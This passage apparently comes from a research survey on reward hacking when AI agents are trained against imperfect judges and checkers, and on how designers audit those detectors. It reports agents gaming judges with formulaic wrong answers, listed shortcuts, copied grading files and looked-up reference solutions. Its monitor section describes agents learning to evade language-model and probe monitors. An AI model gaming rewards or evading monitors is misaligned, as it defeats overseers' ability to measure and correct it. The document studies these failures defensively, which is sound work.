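At a beta of 0.1, the real successes get a weight of 20 × e⁷, or about 21,900. The faulty behavior gets 1 × e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the other failures get 79 × e^0.5, or about 130. When these weights are rescaled to add up to 100%, successes and the faulty behavior each make up about half of the new attempts.

| Beta | Real successes | Faulty behavior | Other failures | Average reward | Share of all failures accepted |
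|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.19 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 4% | 50% | 0.39 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 0.68 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% | 0.85 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 95% | almost 0% | 0.99 | almost 100% |

A lower beta weakens the penalty, so the agent can pursue the reward harder. The reward rises all the way down the table, but true success peaks at about 73% and then falls to 5%. A behavior becomes more common only while the judge accepts it more often than the agent's average attempt. The judge accepts 70% of real successes, so they become more common until the average reward reaches 0.70, and less common after that.

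The judge is the same in every row. F rises from 6% to almost 100% because the agent's failures have changed. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive the judge, because training makes behavior the judge accepts more common.

If the faulty behavior starts out rarer, the problem only takes longer to appear. At 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, the behavior would become as common as the real successes at a beta of about 0.057 instead of 0.1. The gap between its acceptance rate and that of the successes matters more. If the judge also accepted every real success, successes would outnumber the faulty behavior by 20 to 1 at any beta, even with the behavior starting at 1%. False negatives can therefore do more harm than suggested by ZeroGUI's results, in which precision mattered more than recall.

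Developers often train with little or no penalty and stop after a set number of steps, so beta here represents how strongly training optimizes for the judge's approval. Repeatedly training the agent to imitate accepted attempts has the same effect without any penalty. With perfect imitation, the true success rate in this example would rise to 89% after two rounds, then fall below 50% after nine and to about 2% after twenty.

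### Which errors agents find

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how an agent comes to exploit one flaw rather than another. They trained a small language model on math problems, with other models judging its answers. Some of these judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

The researchers predicted that the model would first exploit the flaw that earned it the most rewards at the start. They estimated these rewards by multiplying how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest product in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

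The researchers had to add the patterns to the model's earlier training data. Without this addition, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a model ends up exploiting when several are available, but not how often an ordinary model would find one.

How a judge's error affects true success also depends on what else changes in the agent's behavior when it learns to trigger that error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to an otherwise exact checker. Random errors only slowed learning. When the checker also accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy stopped rising at a lower level. When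 the accepted word was "python", the model wrote imitation Python code with a made-up output, and accuracy fell to near zero.

A lower F at the start did not guarantee a better result. In one test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy leveled off early. They then limited the accepted wrong answers to those on one side of the right one. The checker made fewer errors, but the results got worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

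Not every flaw in a judge leads to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks whose tests had natural gaps, with T still above F. The share of false positives fell in one of three model families and did not grow in the other two. That average doesn't show that close to half of the reward the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a check of the code could have flagged beforehand.

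### Demo2Reward: a nut that never reaches the peg

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task called Assemble-Nut. The judge, an open vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-8B, looked at frames from the attempt and gave a reward of 1 or 0 at every time step. Across five runs, the agent collected more and more reward but never completed the task, and the judge often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

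The simple argument is enough to predict this failure. On clips from correct demonstrations, the judge's acceptance rate was 0.6% when the clip ended with the task complete (T) and 5.3% when it ended earlier (F). Because T was lower than F, the reward favored leaving the task unfinished.

Demo2Reward corrects the judge's instruction before the agent starts training. In simulation, it uses three successful demonstrations, with labels showing whether the task is complete at each moment. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning but stop at successively later moments, so one recording supplies many examples of failure and a few of success.

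A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, a labeled demonstration, the judge's error rates and some clips the judge got wrong. It writes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if the judge does better with it on the clips. Each search repeats this for 100 steps, and the researchers keep the best result from ten searches.

The scoring gives a hundred times as much weight to rejecting failures as to accepting successes, so an instruction that makes the judge reject everything gets a nearly perfect score. A search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a useful one, which is why the researchers run several searches.

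For Assemble-Nut, the judge's final instruction is to check that the gray nut sits fully on the red peg with no visible gap. Some instructions work even though they describe objects wrongly. For example, one calls a blue stick red, which apparently matches how the stick looks to the judge.

| Task | Successes accepted, before and after | Failures accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
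| Stick-Pull | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| PickPlace-Can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

In the main experiments, the judge gave its reward only at the end of each attempt. Agents did better with the repaired instructions than with the original ones, even on NutAssembly-Square, where the judge missed most real successes in the clips. For a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the repaired instruction than with the original, and similar to the rate with the true reward.

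A false-positive rate of zero on these clips is weaker protection than it seems, because all the failures in them are early stages of a correct attempt, and an agent in training can fail in ways that no demonstration contains. If the judge accepts only 7% of successes, any type of failure that it accepts more often than that could come to dominate the agent's behavior. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a 2026 survey, describes an extreme case of an error that a small sample missed. An agent built its own success detector for a placement task and adjusted it on 16 episodes. The detector later declared success on 699 attempts, 91% of which had failed.

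Training can also teach an agent mistakes while improving its real performance. The same survey reports an experiment in which training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points and raised failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success without a significant increase in those failures.

### RLME: accuracy rises, then collapses

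In the worked example, true success improves before it falls. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed this pattern in a language model. Their method, RLME, has an evaluator read each solution and answer a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward rises with the probability that the evaluator answers "yes".

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and used the same model as the evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as when they rewarded it for matching the known answers, so at this stage the model's own judgment was an excellent substitute for them.

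When training continued well past this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or stating that it was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator tended to accept them.

This differs from the collusion that Code-A1 was designed to prevent, because the evaluator isn't rewarded for being lenient. The evaluator doesn't even have to change during training, since accuracy also began to decline with two of the fixed evaluators.

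Adding judges did not prevent the collapse. When the researchers averaged the rewards from four different models, the solver found phrases that most of them rewarded. Giving the evaluator the known answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and 1% worked almost as well.

The reward is the logarithm of the probability of "yes", which may partly explain why known answers on only 1% of problems were enough. Persuading the evaluator to raise that probability from 95% to 99% gains only 0.04. If a known answer lowers it to 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9, or 0.07 on average when this happens on one problem in a hundred. A few checked problems can therefore outweigh a small gain on all the others. They would have less influence if the rewards were 0 and 1.

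Egashira and colleagues tried something similar with such rewards, switching to an exact checker every tenth step. This fixed most of the harm when accuracy had leveled off, but only slowed the collapse in the harder case. Using the exact checker every second step prevented the collapse. How much ground truth training needs therefore depends on the error.

#### More convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how the judge's error rates changed during this kind of training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers and learned to prefer the ones it accepted. The required answer format left out the reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy low.

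Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. T stayed at about 96%, but F rose from 65% to 91%. The gap between them, which the simple argument relies on for training to work, shrank from 31 to 6 percentage points.

To show that the answers had changed and not just the judge, Zhou kept the original judge fixed and gave it the new wrong answers. The original judge also accepted more of them, as did models from other families. Even a panel of three that required a unanimous vote accepted 55%. When the judge had to settle on its own answer before using the proposed one, F on these wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. This suggests that the judge was able to solve the problems but had been influenced by the proposed answers.

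The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the model could write out its reasoning and got most problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap can be far larger for an agent that rarely completes its tasks, because the judge could wrongly pass many more failed attempts.

### A list of trains in place of a rule

Agents learn to satisfy ordinary programs as well as model judges. One such program was the checker in the logic benchmark where models listed labels instead of finding a rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies that benchmark in detail.

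Each task describes some trains and identifies which ones go east. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives every listed train the right direction. A model can pass without finding any pattern by just listing the eastbound trains, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east".

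To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars without changing their properties, then tested the same output again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

They tested models on 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Tasks passed by the shortcut | How many were in the hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 |
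| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini produced more correct rules and also more shortcuts. In one case, GPT-5's answer looked like a general rule but was really a list, because each condition named a specific car.

These comparisons can't establish the cause, since OpenAI has not published how it trained its models. The researchers therefore trained two copies of Olmo 3, an open 7B model, one with the original checker and the other with the checker with renamed trains. For the first copy, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250, then separated, and after 500 steps they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The second copy never developed a gap between the two scores.

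This checker accepts every correct rule, so T is 1, and in the worked example a faulty behavior could not overtake successes under those conditions. But an agent can choose only a strategy, not whether it succeeds, so the relevant comparison is between the two strategies' acceptance rates. On a hard task, looking for a rule may work one time in ten, while a list passes every time. That would explain why shortcuts were concentrated on the harder tasks, with 458 in the upper half of the difficulty range and 40 in the lower half.

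Lyu and colleagues found that agents exploited the judge only on hard problems. Accepted attempts are rare on these problems, and the training formula gives a falsely accepted attempt about 2.6 times as much weight as it would on an easy problem.

### When practice on many tasks spreads an error

An agent usually practices many tasks with one set of weights, so what it learns on one task affects the others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, examined whether this reduces or worsens hacking. They used a tiny model that multiplies single digits, with 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer.

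For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some versions, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. In others, several problems or all 64 shared the same one. The number of errors in the checker was the same in every version.

Consider a wrong answer that the model gives equally often on every problem. Let u be the share of problems on which the checker accepts it, and V the model's average pass rate. An accepted answer earns 1, which is 1 − V above average, and a rejected answer earns 0, which is V below average. The overall push on the wrong answer is

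u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If the pass rate is 60%, training makes a type of error that passes on 80% of problems more common and one that passes on 30% less common. Penalties from the problems where the second type fails can suppress it even where the checker accepts it. Because the pass rate rises as the model improves, an error can spread early in training and fade later.

The full formula gives more weight to problems the model often gets wrong and to problems that strongly affect one another. The formula covers only one of several influences on the model, so it indicates a direction but doesn't predict the final result.

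Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers. When every problem had a different flaw, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all the problems shared one flaw, the average ended at 16.0%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half finished below the starting level. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

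The researchers then gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that learning on one could not affect another. The number of problems sharing the flaw no longer mattered. This is strong evidence that shared weights cause the effect, at least in a model this small.

It also matters which errors designers fix. In another test, the judge accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one unique to that problem. Fixing either kind eliminated 64 errors, but the trained model reached 98.7% true accuracy when the shared answer was fixed and 90.9% when the unique ones were. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 percentage points.

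Li and colleagues have not tested larger models, where a shared error would be a general kind of mistake rather than one identical answer. But the mechanism suggests that the two families of detector differ in how widely an agent can exploit one error. A model judge that accepts confident claims of success may accept them on thousands of tasks, so an agent could learn one habit that works almost everywhere. Generated checks are separate programs, so a wrong distance in one may not recur in the next. That advantage disappears if the model writing the checks keeps making the same mistake, as when several OMNI-EPIC checks counted touching an object as completing the task.

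### When the supply of tasks never ends

None of these experiments used self-proposed tasks. Demo2Reward used standard robot tasks, RLME used GSM8K, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* used a logic benchmark, and *Wrong the Same Way* used a fixed set of multiplications. The supporting experiments on math and programming also used existing or computer-generated problems. To show that reward has diverged from true success, researchers need to know the true success rate, and self-proposed tasks usually come without known answers. Any conclusion about self-proposed tasks is therefore an inference from these results.

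With a fixed set of problems, developers can stop training when accuracy on a test set begins to fall. Rentschler and Roberts note that this would have avoided RLME's collapse, though the evaluator's weakness would remain. A system that keeps inventing tasks has no natural stopping point, and its designers can't tell from the reward when true success has peaked. They could monitor whether reward and true success diverge, but they would need some trusted labels.

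A longer run also gives rare flaws more chances. In the experiments with planted patterns, a pattern took off after it had earned 234 to 804 rewards. Without planting, such patterns appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, with 256 responses per step, a judge that accepted them all would give out that many rewards in roughly 8,000 to 29,000 steps, so the 300-step runs were too short to reach that point. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the 19 responses involved several patterns and other training could make such behavior rarer before it spread.

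New tasks can help if their detectors make different mistakes. A habit that exploits one detector's mistake then fails on the next task, so training discourages it. More variety offers little protection when a single judge makes the same mistake on every task, because each new task can reward the same habit.

The proposer can make shortcuts more attractive by keeping tasks difficult. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, honest effort earns an average reward of 0.82 on tasks the agent completes 90% of the time, but only 0.18 on tasks it completes 10% of the time. A shortcut that always passes earns 1 on both. If the agent adopts the shortcut, the high acceptance rate may lead the proposer to set harder tasks, where honest effort earns even less.

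Some systems have rules that would interrupt this cycle. ZeroGUI skips tasks on which the judge accepts every attempt, and Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for tasks that the solver always gets right. Once a shortcut passed every time on a task, these rules would remove that task and leave those on which the shortcut sometimes failed. Training would then stop strengthening the shortcut, but the agent would already have learned it.

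## How designers audit success detectors

Rewards alone can't show whether an agent is getting better at its tasks, so designers compare some of the detector's verdicts with better evidence. They can test tasks and checks before training and examine what the agent did to earn its rewards. The developers of Occamy-1.0, released in September 2026, did both.

### Occamy-1.0: rewards for made-up work

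The Accio Team automatically generated many of the training tasks for Occamy-1.0, its model for office work. The team's report, *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), describes tasks that required abilities the agent didn't have. In some, the agent had to interpret images through an outside service that it had no working access to. An agent could still earn a reward by making up something plausible.

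The team first checks that the task is feasible. A reference run must complete it with the same tools the agent will have, and deliberately bad runs must score lower. A reference run shows that a solution exists, but the agent may lack the information to find it. So the team also checks that every identifier the agent needs appears in the request, in material the agent can see, or in something it can search. This would catch the Self-Challenging task that required the agent to return a thermostat but didn't identify the customer's account.

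The second safeguard is to hide the answers from the agent. During training, agents had found answers in public copies of the source datasets and in grading files that were added to their workspace too early. The system now adds the grading files only after the agent's process has ended.

For tasks that change a service's data, the system also compares the service's own log of changes with the log of the agent's tool calls. Except for calls that shouldn't change anything, every entry in each log must have a match in the other. This prevents the agent from getting credit for an update it only claims to have made and reveals changes that bypassed the tools.

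This comparison doesn't catch an agent that only reads data, because reading changes nothing. The team gives the example of an infeasible task whose required tool doesn't work. An agent may still pass by reading the database behind the service, so isolated workspaces and limits on tool access are needed to prevent that. Such bypasses can also distort task selection. Designers often keep tasks that the agent passes occasionally, and a few bypasses make an impossible task look difficult but feasible. The team now applies the same isolation when it selects tasks as when it trains on them.

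Finally, the team audits whole trajectories. Rule-based detectors look for signs of tampering and for high rewards after unusually little work. A second stage reviews each trajectory in the context of its task, and suspicious ones get another independent review. The team then compares the most serious cases with the raw tool record. It confirms a hack only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the grading. It uses confirmed cases to improve the rules.

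The latest audit covered 4,352 trajectories and confirmed four hacks, all on the same task. The team concludes that, for a model of this size, hacking came mainly from defects in the tasks and the grading, not from strategic deception by the model. The fact that all four hacks were on one task supports this, since a model with a general tendency to cheat would probably have cheated on other tasks too. But four is a minimum, because the team left cases with missing evidence unconfirmed. The count also excludes ordinary mistakes that the grader accepted, so it doesn't measure the grader's false positives.

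### What 50 labeled attempts can show

People estimate how many false positives a detector produces by labeling a random sample of attempts by hand. In Self-Challenging Agents, Zhou and colleagues labeled 50 attempts at tasks that had passed every filter and found no false positives. They concluded that the failure cases had eliminated false positives.

If a share p of all attempts are false positives, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 50 and p = 5.8%, that chance is 5%. A sample of 50 with no false positives therefore rules out rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. The limit is roughly 3/n. In a training set of 12,000 attempts, a rate of 6% would mean about 700 false positives.

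The uncertainty is greater for the attempts that earn a reward, because there are fewer of them. If the checks accepted 10 of the 50 attempts and all 10 were judged correctly, the error rate among accepted attempts could still be as high as 26%, which would put precision at 74%. The sample therefore can't establish that no false positives remain, but it is still good evidence that failure cases help, since the design without them produced clear false positives.

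How people label the attempts also affects an audit's results. One of the researchers did all the labeling, and the interface showed the check's code and verdict next to each attempt. A labeler who sees the verdict may be inclined to agree with it. Adding a second labeler would show how much the labels depend on personal judgment.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Occamy's four hacks came from one task, so a sample of many attempts at a few tasks could easily miss the faulty task or include it repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by collecting 50 tasks for each set of 50 attempts.

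### Why accepted attempts need their own sample

If an agent succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, the earlier detector, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, accepts 45 successes and 95 failures. A random sample of 100 attempts would contain only about 14 accepted ones, too few for a useful estimate of precision. People would have to label about 700 random attempts to get 100 accepted ones. Drawing 100 directly from the accepted attempts gives the same information about precision with about a seventh of the labels.

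Designers also check a separate sample of rejected attempts to see how many successes the detector missed. They then weight each group by its size to estimate the overall success rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a finer version of this method that groups outputs by a model's stated confidence. The confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the accuracy comes from labeling a random sample within each group. Designers could also group attempts by a judge's score from 0 to 100. The preference pairs that SIMA 2's developers used to tune their rubric wouldn't work for this, because they don't show whether either attempt succeeded.

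An audit needs large enough samples of both flagged and unflagged runs. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) used rules to flag cheating in agents' logs, then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs contained no cheating, and neither did any of the unflagged runs. But unflagged runs are usually far more numerous, and finding no cheating in 50 of them doesn't rule out cheating in just under 6% of the rest. Suppose the rules flagged 50 runs in 1,000, of which about 47 were real cases. If just under 6% of the other 950 also contained cheating, the rules would have missed about 55 cases.

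### Why an audit goes out of date

An audit measures a detector's errors on the attempts of one agent at one time. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating varied enormously between models:

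| Model | Passed tasks with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

A common method was to look up the reference solution in the project's version history. Network access and other settings differed between the runs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the model. They do show that an old audit can be badly misleading, because an audit of these tests with Opus 4.7 would have greatly underestimated the problem with Fable 5.

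The agent also changes within a single training run, which makes it risky to measure a judge's errors once and correct for them afterward. If A is the share of attempts that the judge accepts, the true success rate is

b = (A − F) / (T − F)

With A = 14%, T = 90% and F = 10%, this gives 5%. If training has since raised F to 12%, the true rate is 2.6%, about half the estimate. The problem is worse on hard tasks, because false positives account for most of A.

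*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested the alternatives in a simulation with 48 kinds of trajectory, each with its own rate of judge error. Correcting the judge with 600 old labels gave estimates with an average error of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 21% of the new agent's attempts were of kinds that had enough old labels, because it behaved differently. With 4,800 old labels, the average error was still 0.077. Labeling a random 12% of the new attempts reduced the average error to about 0.02.

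The new labels correct the judge's total. Suppose the judge accepts 300 of 1,000 new attempts, and people label a random 120 of them. The judge had accepted 36 of those 120, but only 24 of the 120 succeeded. The judge's rate is 10 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate for all 1,000 is 20% instead of 30%. The correction doesn't require the judge to make the same mistakes as before. The same reasoning applies when the setting changes, as FailBench's large differences between robot sources suggest.

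### Five other audits

Designers can supplement hand-labeled samples with cheaper tests, each of which has a blind spot:

| Audit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that do nothing or fail on purpose | Detectors that accept almost anything, or ignore a condition that the attempt breaks | Failures that nobody thought to try |
| Tasks with known answers mixed into training | Habits that win false acceptances on many kinds of task | Errors that occur only on self-proposed tasks |
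| Final tests on human-written tasks with independent checks | Training that raised the reward but not the skill | Skills outside the tests, and which verdicts were wrong |
| A second judge from another model family | Mistakes peculiar to the first judge | Mistakes that both judges make |
| An alarm when reward and an independent measure part | The stage at which training starts to do harm | Small gaps, and whatever the independent measure leaves out |

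#### Doing nothing, or failing on purpose

*Self-Challenging Agents* reports that an agent could pass many of Tau-Bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, because the check can't distinguish inaction from a correct refusal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

On *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that use several services, an agent that sent one uninformative reply and stopped passed none of the 397 validation tasks. Because the run covered every validation task, there is no sampling uncertainty about that agent's result. The run doesn't show whether an agent that did half the work would pass. Occamy's developers test partial and incorrect work with runs that leave out a required update, change the wrong record or make the same change twice. Like the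 failure cases in Self-Challenging Agents, these tests find only the gaps that their author thinks of.

#### Known answers during training

In the RLME experiments, known answers on 1% of the problems were enough to keep accuracy stable. Designers can also leave the results on problems with known answers out of the reward and use them only for measurement. In both cases, these problems have to resemble the rest, or an agent could learn to work honestly on the ones it recognizes and take shortcuts elsewhere.

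Impossible tasks are an easy source of test cases with known answers. ImpossibleBench, for example, contains programming tasks that an AI system can pass only by cheating. A designer could likewise ask an office agent to edit a file that doesn't exist. This would test for false claims of success, but it wouldn't show whether the detector recognizes subtle mistakes in feasible work.

#### Tests written by people

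Human-written tests don't depend on the training detector, but they also need checking. In *VeriCUA*, the verifier accepted 28 OSWorld attempts that the official evaluator had marked as failures. About 18 of those were real successes.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had passed. For 78 of them, there was evidence of a working solution that the agents hadn't found. Another 14 had a faulty reference solution, 8 had infrastructure problems, and 4 could be passed only through an exploit. The evidence on the remaining 21 was insufficient. A low score can therefore reflect broken tests as well as a weak agent.

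#### A second opinion

VeriCUA's developers used a model from a different family than their verifier's to find the evaluator's mistakes. This model judged each disputed attempt without access to the earlier verdicts and could answer that it was unsure.

Luo and colleagues used a more adversarial arrangement. If the first judge considered a pass legitimate, a second judge tried to show that the agent had cheated. If the first judge found fault, the second checked its evidence. Another model settled disagreements, and the process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

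To validate the result, two of the researchers labeled 39 attempts and agreed on the exact category of 31. The judges matched them on all 31, which by the earlier calculation is still consistent with an error rate of up to 9%. The comparison excluded the eight attempts the researchers disagreed on, which are the ones a judge is most likely to have trouble with.

#### An alarm

An alarm needs regular measurements that the detector didn't produce, such as fresh hand labels. With 100 accepted attempts labeled in each round, a fall in precision from 90% to 70% would be obvious, but a fall to 85% could easily be chance. Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of one, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* uses a statistical method for repeated checks that limits the overall chance of a false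 alarm.

Occamy's developers also track the number of turns, the length of each trajectory and the pattern of tool calls. If these change while the reward stays flat, someone investigates. Choosing what to inspect this way takes little effort, but a change in behavior can be an improvement. In one run, the reward began to rise only after the agent's use of parallel tool calls had stabilized.

### Monitors that look for cheating

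A designer can also run a second model during training that looks for cheating and reduces the reward for it. In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda tested such monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in three settings that each had a known loophole. The model could pass programming tasks by replacing the function that ran the tests, earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or raise the score of a biography by inventing facts. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

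One kind of monitor was a larger language model that read the response, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activity. Both were fairly accurate on examples collected before training.

On the programming tasks, most runs learned to cheat despite the monitors, and the agents also learned to get past the monitor. When the larger language model was the monitor, the share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly linked to the monitor's mistakes, so no single trick explains the result. When the probe was the monitor, the agent first exploited the probe's existing blind spots, then changed its own internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's score.

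#### Why accuracy before training predicted little

The researchers simulated monitors that made random mistakes to separate the effect of accuracy from that of vulnerability to exploitation. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, because an agent can't learn to trigger a random error.

How often the monitor catches cheating can determine whether cheating earns more than honest work. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the published averages imply a penalty of 3 for each flagged response. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a cheating response earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An agent that honestly solves 35% of the problems, with 10% of its responses wrongly flagged, earns more, averaging 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 per response. But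 if the agent finds a style of cheating that the monitor catches only 45% of the time, cheating earns 2.15 on average.

Problem difficulty changes this balance too. An agent that solves only 20% of the problems earns 0.8 from honest work, which is no more than it would earn by cheating under the 90% monitor. In the experiments, every unmonitored run on the hardest set of problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set.

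#### What helped

Four language models performed similarly as monitors before the agent's training, but the more capable ones generally remained more effective during it. With GLM 5.1 as the monitor, the agent solved 19.4% of the programming tasks after training, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Once an agent had learned to evade one monitor, other monitors offered limited protection. In runs where Qwen3 235B lost 43 percentage points of accuracy, three language models not used in the training lost 30 to 34 points.

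Weak penalties didn't stop the cheating, while strong ones reduced it but gave the agent more reason to evade the monitor. In the harshest setup, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged responses from the training data stopped the agent from changing its internal activity to avoid the probe, but it could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had never detected.

Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements, including stronger judges, lower flagging thresholds and easier problems. In the medical setting, agreement with wrong diagnoses fell to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography setting, the improved language-model monitor suppressed the invention of facts, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. No method completely removed cheating without somewhat reducing performance.

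These experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about, which probably made good monitors easier to build. A monitor can still be worth using, but once it affects the reward, it becomes another detector for the agent to satisfy. Designers should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training. They also need some human labels, because evasion can carry over to monitor models the agent has never encountered.

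### Keeping the detector out of reach

An agent that can read or change its detector doesn't need trial and error to find the detector's weaknesses. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents have tried to find out how they were being scored. Designers therefore have to keep the detector, its files and its answers out of the agent's reach.

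In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Solving the task honestly took about eight tool calls. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 instead found a folder of grading data and copied the answers in two calls. When it could no longer access the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, blocking access to the folder and similar changes reduced cheating by 88% without lowering the rate of correct solutions. The final grader runs outside the agent's workspace and recomputes the answers on hidden data.

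When Luo and colleagues repaired existing benchmarks, they found that blocking the route one agent had used sometimes wasn't enough, because an agent could reach the same protected information another way. They now replay the recorded exploit, let agents make new attempts, and audit any passes by the original standard. They also confirm that an honest solution still works. If no new attempt passes legitimately, they don't consider the repaired task ready for use.

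Isolation can protect a generated check fairly well, since the agent never has to interact with its code. It protects a model judge less, because the judge has to read a record that the agent helped create.

### What the audits cost

Self-proposed tasks are supposed to save people from writing tasks and tests, so an audit that took as much work would defeat the purpose. For Self-Challenging Agents, labeling four sets of 50 attempts took eight hours, or 2.4 minutes per attempt. At that speed, the work compares as follows:

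| Accepted attempts labeled | Time needed | Highest error rate still plausible if all were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours | 6% |
| 300 | 12 hours | 1% |
| 12,000 | 480 hours | Close to 0% |

If writing a task and its test takes half an hour, which is probably optimistic for office work, 800 tasks take 400 hours. Labeling 300 accepted attempts at five points during training takes 60 hours. Writing 8,000 tasks would take 4,000 hours, but the audit would still take 60, because the required sample size depends on the precision designers want and hardly at all on the number of tasks. The audit takes longer with more environments or longer training, since each new setting or changed agent needs fresh labels.

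Automated audits also cost money. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* reports that 28,801 attempts cost $105,933, or about $3.70 each. At a wage of $50 an hour, a label that takes 2.4 minutes costs $2. Terminal-Bench attempts would take longer to label than simple retail ones, but the comparison suggests that human labels needn't be the most expensive part of an audit. Designers who run dozens of attempts to test whether a task is feasible could easily spend more on those attempts than on labels.

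The savings are smallest when a labeler has to redo the work to check it. Confirming a skateboard return takes a couple of minutes, but checking a financial reconciliation might take an accountant an hour. MultiVerse omits a human baseline because having people complete hundreds of tasks by hand would have been too expensive. At an hour per label, an audit of 300 labels would take 300 hours, and five audits would take longer than writing the 800 tasks in the earlier example.
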